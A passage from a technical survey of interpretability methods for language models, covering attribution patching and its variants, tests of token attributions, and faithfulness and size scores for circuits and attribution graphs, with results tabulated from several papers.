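Here o_c is the vector that component c adds at the final position, u_Mary and u_John are the two names' unembedding vectors, and S is the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The formula leaves out the normalisation's centring and learned scaling. The parts add up to the logit difference once one includes the original embedding and any constant biases. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* reports that one such bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, when the total difference is about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped cancels this bias.

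Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. S-Inhibition heads influence the answer by changing what Name Movers attend to, so their scores can be near zero even if the model depends on them.

### Attribution patching and its edge versions

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the full effect of a patch. If a component's activation is a on the prompt x and a′ on its counterfactual x′, then:

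estimated effect = (a′ − a) · gradient of M with respect to a, taken on x

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients for every component. Exact patching of each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda presents it as a way to generate hypotheses, with exact patching used to check the highest-scoring components.

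Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection from component u to a later component v as:

EAP(u, v) = (o′_u − o_u) · gradient of M with respect to v's input

where o_u and o′_u are u's outputs on the two prompts. This covers all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small at the same cost as attribution patching.

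Both methods inherit the saturation problem. They also fail completely if M is the KL divergence from the model's normal output. That divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unaltered prompt, so every gradient, and therefore every score, is zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which addresses both problems. EAP-IG runs the model on m blends of the two prompts' embeddings and uses the average gradient in the EAP formula. Hanna and colleagues found m = 5 sufficient. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes another version that blends activations instead of embeddings and must repeat the process for each layer.

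Adding steps doesn't make EAP-IG converge to the exact effect of a patch, because EAP-IG blends the embeddings, which changes every activation at once, while a patch changes only one. Integrated gradients does converge to the exact effect if it blends a single component's activation and keeps the prompt fixed, but this requires separate runs for each component.

| Score | What it credits | Passes per prompt or prompt pair |
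|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Tokens | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Tokens | m forward, m backward |
| Attention weight, rollout | Tokens | 1 forward |
| Direct logit attribution | Components | 1 forward |
| Attribution patching | Components | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP | Connections | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | Connections | about m + 1 forward, m backward |
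| EAP-IG, blended activations | Connections | about m forward and m backward per layer |
| Exact patching | Components or connections | 1 forward for each one tested |

### How closely the estimates match exact patching

Attribution patching scores can be far from the exact effects. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution patching (EAP) scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects.

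Nanda reports that the estimates are decent for patches to small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for patches to the whole residual stream at a position. A head's output is a small part of the stream, so changing it barely affects the later layer normalisations. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, so a straight-line approximation is less suitable.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components:

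- Saturated attention. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to a query or key barely moves the weights, so the gradient is almost zero. A full patch might still redirect the head. Their remedy recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for later steps, at an extra cost of less than two forward passes.
- Cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. Their remedy repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates.

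*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass. Relevance patching (RelP) treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. It also treats a nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, equal to the function's output divided by its input. In the saturation example, that constant is 1/2 at x = 2, so the estimated change from 0 is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is correct. The rule is not always exact. Starting from 0.5, the true change is 0.5 but the estimate is 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

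RelP costs the same as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. The table gives Pearson correlations for five of them, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
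| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. Its correlations were much lower in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the near-perfect results on small models may not hold for larger ones. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the true values would still score 1.

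In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest exact effects, then divided by the range of exact effects. For attribution patching, this relative error ran from 7.4% to 68.7% across 14 combinations of model and task.

They attribute most of the error to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes as the patch proceeds. Writing δ for a′ − a and H for the matrix of second derivatives:

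exact effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, and their correction adds the second. A multi-step version divides the patch into several smaller ones and corrects each. The table compares the relative errors for attention heads, alongside integrated gradients applied to one head at a time:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
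|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too costly |

The one-step correction doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a second-order formula. It would not help in the saturation example either, because min(x, 1) has no curvature at x = 2. The results on facts are harder to explain, because integrated gradients on a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. An error of 40% after ten steps suggests either a very abrupt response or a difference between what the two procedures measure.

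By Zhang and Wang's count, the correction also takes more computation than exact patching. It needs one forward and two backward passes per head, whereas exact patching needs one forward pass per head and has no error. The analysis is therefore more useful for explaining why attribution patching fails than for replacing exact patching.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used exact patches to correct the estimates for components they didn't patch. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Their method has four steps:

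1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Patch a small sample exactly, drawn equally from components with small, medium and large estimates.
3. Add the sample's median error to every estimate not yet checked.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

If the sampled errors (exact effect minus estimate) are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.204. The median better describes the error for a typical component because the one large error doesn't distort it.

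The method used 256 exact patches per layer on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B. It lowered the average error by 17% on the indirect-object task, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on facts. The baseline used the same computing time for exact patches of the largest estimates, which is much stronger than plain attribution patching. In Qwen3-32B the reductions were 14% to 18%.

The measured error depends on which components are sampled. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error for the components with the largest estimates, it nearly doubled on the indirect-object task. The method and its baseline both found almost all of the ten largest effects, so the method's advantage is that it estimates the many small effects more accurately.

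A component's error also tends to recur across prompts, so exact patches on earlier prompts can correct the estimate of its average effect on later ones. This correction reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% on facts in two models, but increased it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, where the components chosen for measurement probably had unrepresentative errors.

### Testing scores for input tokens

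A patching estimate can be checked against an exact value, but the importance of a token has no agreed definition, so researchers test token scores indirectly. The removal test deletes or blanks out the k highest-scoring tokens, and a large fall in the predicted answer's probability supports the method. The retention test keeps only those k tokens, and a small fall supports the method. Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen tokens.

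The tests can disagree about the same token. Suppose a model gives "a dull and tedious film" a 95% chance of being a negative review. Removing "dull" might lower this only to 93%, because "tedious" remains, while keeping only "dull" might give 90%. "Dull" then seems unimportant when it is removed, even though it is nearly sufficient on its own, as happens with redundant components. Altered text is also unlike the text the model saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not tell whether a bad result came from the unnatural input, the model or the attribution method.

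A third test randomises the model's weights. If the scores barely change, they can't reflect what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for image models in 2018 and found that heat maps from guided backpropagation stayed much the same after they randomised the upper layers. Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights, not that they rank the tokens correctly.

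Different attribution methods often rank features differently for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered such disagreement in their daily work. The paper's measures of disagreement include feature agreement, which is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only features in the same position. If one method's top three tokens are "not", "good", "film" and another's are "good", "not", "the", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

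Two attribution methods can give different scores without either being wrong. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different scores for min(x₁, x₂), even though the function is fully known, because they divide credit by different rules. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are correct either, since a developer can train a model to increase it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by including agreement in the model's training objective.

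### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also constructed a very different attention pattern that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that an attention heat map does not identify the words responsible for a prediction.

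Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention for one input at a time while leaving the rest of the network fixed, even though the two are trained together. On some of the datasets, a network with fixed uniform attention did about as well as the original, so those datasets were a poor test of whether attention matters. They also trained whole networks to make predictions similar to the original's with different attention patterns. To compare the patterns, they gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately, and it did better with the original weights than with uniform weights or those from the altered networks.

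Jain and Wallace showed that many attention patterns can be compatible with the same prediction, so a given pattern may not be the only possible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned pattern can still contain useful information about which words matter.

Neither study covers how attention builds up over the layers of a transformer. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn. The rank correlation between raw attention and the effect of blanking was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, reached 0.71 in the last layer. But in a DistilBERT model that classified film reviews, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The improvement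 may therefore be specific to the simple grammar task.

Attention and rollout also give the same scores for every possible output, so they can't distinguish words that support "Mary" from words that support "John". *AtMan* (2023) compared rollout with its own method, which suppresses attention to each token and measures the effect on a chosen output. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1 and AtMan's was 73.7. Rollout was at a disadvantage because it was designed for models that can attend in both directions. Attention weights are best read as describing where a head draws its information from. Showing that the information affected the answer requires an intervention.

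### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that integrated gradients, Shapley-based scores and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem requires that:

- the method is complete;
- the method is linear, so that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores;
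- the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

A one-variable case shows how completeness causes the problem. The functions min(x, 1), x/2 and min(x, 3 − x) all equal 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at an input of x = 2, so any complete method must give x a score of 1. But increasing x slightly from 2 leaves the first function unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. A researcher therefore can't tell from the score what a small change in x would do.

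The theorem describes a result that can occur but doesn't occur for every model or question. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, answers this question directly but doesn't measure the total change from 0 to 2. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly on suitably altered inputs, which can outperform complicated attribution methods. Attribution patching fits this advice fairly well, because it estimates a defined effect that a researcher can check by patching.

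*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rely on them to different degrees. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and one model uses only the first while another uses only the second. Their predictions are identical. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The contradiction can only be avoided by leaving the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The theorem still allows a faithful ranking for one fixed model, but retraining the model on the same data may change that ranking.

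## Faithfulness and size scores for whole circuits

Attribution scores rank components and connections one at a time, but a behaviour usually depends on many of them working together. Researchers therefore select a set of them, called a circuit, and test it as a whole. They let the circuit run normally, ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

### The indirect-object circuit

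Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, each at particular token positions, or 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it works roughly like this:

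1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information by another route. Previous Token heads have already copied the first "John" to the position after it, and the Induction heads find that copy.
2. At the final "to", S-Inhibition heads read this record and steer the Name Movers away from "John". They pass on both the name and its position, and the position matters more.
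3. The Name Movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes the two Negative Name Movers and eight Backup Name Movers. Wang and colleagues found the backups when they ablated all the Name Movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in their main experiments, and when they ablated every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

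### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the average when only the circuit C runs normally. Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. Their first criterion, faithfulness, requires a small gap between the two averages:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

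The gap was 0.46. Since F(M) is 3.56, the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out things that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough to produce the right answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the explanation. The completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the same parts are missing from both. For every subset K of the circuit, this quantity should be small:

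incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If C and K are both C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still works through C₂, so the incompleteness is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads such as all the Name Movers, and a greedy search that added heads to K one by one to make the gap as large as possible. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Most of the subsets from this search contained heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

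A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it scores better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Minimality guards against unnecessary parts. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some subset K for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

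minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

K is needed because circuits can be redundant. If a circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one part of C₁ has no effect unless C₂ is also removed. All 26 heads passed, but the test was easy to pass, because effects as small as about 1% of the model's logit difference counted and the researchers could choose the K that gave each head its largest effect.

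*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses logic gates to describe redundancy. It combines damaging and restoring experiments to classify connections as AND, OR or additive. It reports that OR gates typically link backup paths, which damaging experiments alone can miss.

Later work often uses "completeness" to mean a quicker test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to language models of up to 9 billion parameters. It measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model runs. A perfect circuit scores 0. This checks only one of Wang and colleagues' subsets, the one in which K is the entire circuit.

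### Setting the zero point

Recovering 87% of a logit difference sounds impressive only if a circuit with nothing in it would recover close to 0%. Mueller and colleagues build this comparison into the score:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] ÷ [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the average logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

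The zero point of f is the empty circuit's logit difference, which depends on the ablation. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and a circuit has 3.10. If the empty circuit's logit difference is 0, meaning both names are equally likely, f is 3.10/3.56 = 0.87. If the replacement activations come from prompts where "John" is the right answer, the empty circuit's logit difference is about −3.56, and f is 6.66/7.12 = 0.94. If the replacement activations left the empty circuit at 1.5, f would be 1.60/2.06 = 0.78.

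### Six choices that define an ablation

How much a score can change with the method is the subject of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024). They list six choices that a researcher must make:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole heads and MLPs; queries, keys and values separately; neurons; learned features |
| Type of component | Nodes, connections (edges), or entire paths from input to output |
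| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value on another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set to change | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Ablating everything outside the circuit on a clean prompt tests whether the circuit can maintain the behaviour, while ablating the circuit itself tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run is an easier test to pass than ablating everything outside the circuit, because the restored activations can also influence the output through connections that the circuit leaves out.

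Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit. The 87% came from ablating nodes by replacing their activations with averages, treating each token position separately. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered them. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100%, meaning the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does, and some scored below 0%, meaning the wrong name has the advantage.

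Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections between heads at specific positions, so the version that ablates connections at specific positions best matches their hypothesis. Its median score was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made Wang's team much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

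The score also depended on smaller details. The original averages used about seven sentences per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more. It was also higher for sentences that name John before Mary than for those that name Mary first.

Even the order of averaging matters. Suppose a dataset has two prompts:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
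|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

Wang and colleagues average the logit differences first and then divide, which here gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Dividing first and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. This second method gives more weight to prompts on which the full model only slightly prefers one name. A prompt with a difference of 0.01 in the full model and 1 in the circuit would score 10,000%. Such small differences in the full model probably explain why Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

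A ratio of means avoids these outliers but hides the variation between prompts. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst cases as well as averages.

### Compiled models with a known circuit

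Testing a model whose circuit is already known might settle which ablation is right. Tracr makes such models by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer, without training. Miller and colleagues studied two of them. One, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has two layers with one attention head each, but it doesn't use the first attention layer or the second MLP.

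One connection in X-Proportion runs from the input embeddings to the second layer's head. The head uses this connection only to get the tokens' positions, which are encoded the same way in every prompt. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its value is replaced with zeros, because that removes the position information, but not if it is replaced with its value from another prompt, because that leaves the position information unchanged.

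An earlier comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, which is right when the ablation replaces activations with zeros. But the algorithms replaced activations with values from other prompts, or approximated doing so, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues matched the correct circuit to the ablation and adapted the algorithms to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

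So even complete knowledge of the program doesn't determine a single correct circuit, because the researcher must first decide whether finding a token's position is part of the task. In the indirect-object task, if activations outside the circuit were replaced with zeros, the circuit would have to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing them with averages takes that behavior as given, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

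### The circuit track of MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes most of these choices so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. Its tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual.

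Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that help the model do well. The other is to find everything that affects its behaviour, including components that make it worse. They therefore use two scores. If C_k is the circuit that a method finds when it may use a share k of the model's connections, then:

CPR = area under f(C_k) as k goes from 0 to 1

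CMD = area under |1 − f(C_k)| as k goes from 0 to 1

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size has a CPR of 1.3 and a CMD of 0.3. If the faithfulness were 0.7 at every size, the CPR would be 0.7 but the CMD would still be 0.3.

To compare circuits made of different units, the benchmark expresses them all in connections. A node counts as all its outgoing connections, and part of a node counts as a proportional share of them:

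size of C = Σ over connections (u, v) in C of (coordinates of u in C ÷ all coordinates of u)

If a component has 200 outgoing connections and the circuit includes 96 of its 768 output coordinates, the component adds 200 × 96/768 = 25 to the circuit's size. Dividing the total by the number of possible connections gives the share k.

The table gives CMD for three combinations of model and task. The last column shows how well each method's scores separate the connections in a known indirect-object circuit from the rest, in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use that circuit. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. EAP is edge attribution patching, and EAP-IG is its version with integrated gradients.

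| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too costly | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP with averages as replacements | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
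| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too costly | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average over all the tasks and both scores. Node-level methods did poorly, probably because including a node also includes all its outgoing connections, even those the task doesn't need. EAP did much better on GPT-2 with counterfactual replacements than with averages (0.03 against 0.29). This is partly because the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual replacements, which fits Miller and colleagues' point about matching the ablation.

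Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen-2.5 and the known circuit, even though it measures each connection's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow. They also note that it tests connections one at a time, so it can miss interactions between them.

CMD depends little on how faithful very small circuits are. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of connections to 100%, and joins the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 50% would score 0.75, the same as the random result on GPT-2. A method with zero faithfulness at sizes up to 2% but full faithfulness from 5% onwards would score about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG. In GPT-2 small, 5% is more than 1,600 connections, far too many for a person to follow.

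On the model with a known circuit, EAP with averages separates the circuit's connections from the others better than EAP with counterfactuals does (0.78 against 0.73), despite a much worse CMD on GPT-2. This is only one specially trained model, but it shows that a method can reproduce behaviour well without being the best at identifying the connections behind it.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The table compares each team's main entry with EAP-IG on the private test set for indirect objects:

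| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Filter for stable signs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Scores for whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The first team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. This gave the highest CPR on both models.

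The second team noticed that some connections score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. They resampled the training data, removed connections whose sign was unstable, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with positive scores. They also replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent connections acts as regularisation. It didn't always help. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

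The third team scored entire paths from input to output instead of single connections. This worked well on GPT-2 but not on Qwen-2.5.

The improvements in CMD are only about 0.01, but EAP-IG left little room for more on this task. The differences in CPR are larger but harder to interpret, because a CPR far above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more than the model does. They do so by leaving out components that oppose that answer. For any one series of circuits, CPR can't differ from 1 by more than CMD, so the CPR and CMD results must come from different circuits. A method with a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 2.43 has therefore found two explanations of the same behaviour, and only the one with the low CMD closely matches the model.

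### Circuit size depends on the unit

A circuit's size is hard to interpret without knowing which units were counted. Arora and colleagues found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They described MLPs in two ways, by their neurons and by the coordinates of the vector that each MLP adds to the residual stream. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output coordinates. They attribute this difference to the MLP's nonlinear function, which acts on individual neurons but not on individual output coordinates.

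About 200 neurons chosen by relevance patching were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made from SAE latents were about the same size, which undercuts a common reason for training SAEs. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. Only MLP neurons are counted, and the attention heads run as usual.

The measured size of a circuit depends on whether one counts units or connections. The circuit for one grammatical choice has a few hundred units, but when Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections between them, they needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

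A single connection can also be large. In GPT-2 small, MIB counts the link from one head's output to a later head's queries as one connection, but it amounts to a 64 × 64 table of 4,096 numbers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses the finest possible units. A node is one neuron, one coordinate of an attention head, or one point where a component reads or writes a single coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single non-zero weight.

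Circuits in these units would be huge in an ordinary model, so they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, fixing each removed node at its average over the training data.

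The sparse model and a dense model predicted code equally well, but the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges at the same task loss. Its circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the model uses 9 of them for this task.

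A small circuit is only useful if it captures what the model does. Gao and colleagues tested this for a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens. If the unpruned model works the same way, a longer list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model and dense models of similar ability both made those mistakes. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence of this than a faithfulness score on the original prompts.

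The sixteen-fold difference may exaggerate how tangled dense models are. It is based on counts of single neurons and coordinates, so a simple computation spread over many coordinates in a dense model would look complicated. The method also requires training a new, sparse model, which is very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not kept such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

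### Scores for attribution graphs

The circuits above cover a whole task, while an attribution graph describes how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it imitates MLPs with a large set of sparsely active latents, but each latent can contribute to the output of the MLP in its own layer and of every later MLP.

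For a given prompt, the attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed at their usual values, and error nodes supply whatever part of each MLP's output the latents fail to reproduce. This guarantees that the graph's output matches the model's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the graph explains anything. A more useful measure is how much of the output depends on the error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

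To answer it, they take the absolute value of every connection and rescale each node's incoming connections to add up to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Two scores follow:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that begins at the input tokens and passes only through latents, not error nodes.
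- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 75% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is the share of the output's input that traces back to tokens, 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score averages the non-error share of each node's input, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the latent, which gives (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8 = 0.78. Completeness is higher because it counts all of the output's input from the latent as non-error, even though part of the latent's own input comes from an error node.

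Long paths therefore lower the replacement score. On one prompt in a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer. The cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and the ordinary set 0.37, although their completeness scores were almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). The replacement scores probably differed because the cross-layer version merges latents that repeat the same information across layers. On another prompt, its paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary transcoders. If about 80% of the input survives each step, 60% remains after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7.

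Merging steps makes a graph easier to read but can misrepresent the model. In one example, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark appear to reinforce each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the model does work that way, the cross-layer graph is the less accurate one, even though it scores better.

Researchers usually make a graph readable by removing the less influential nodes, which they can count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A completeness score without the number of nodes is therefore as uninformative as a faithfulness score without the size of the circuit.

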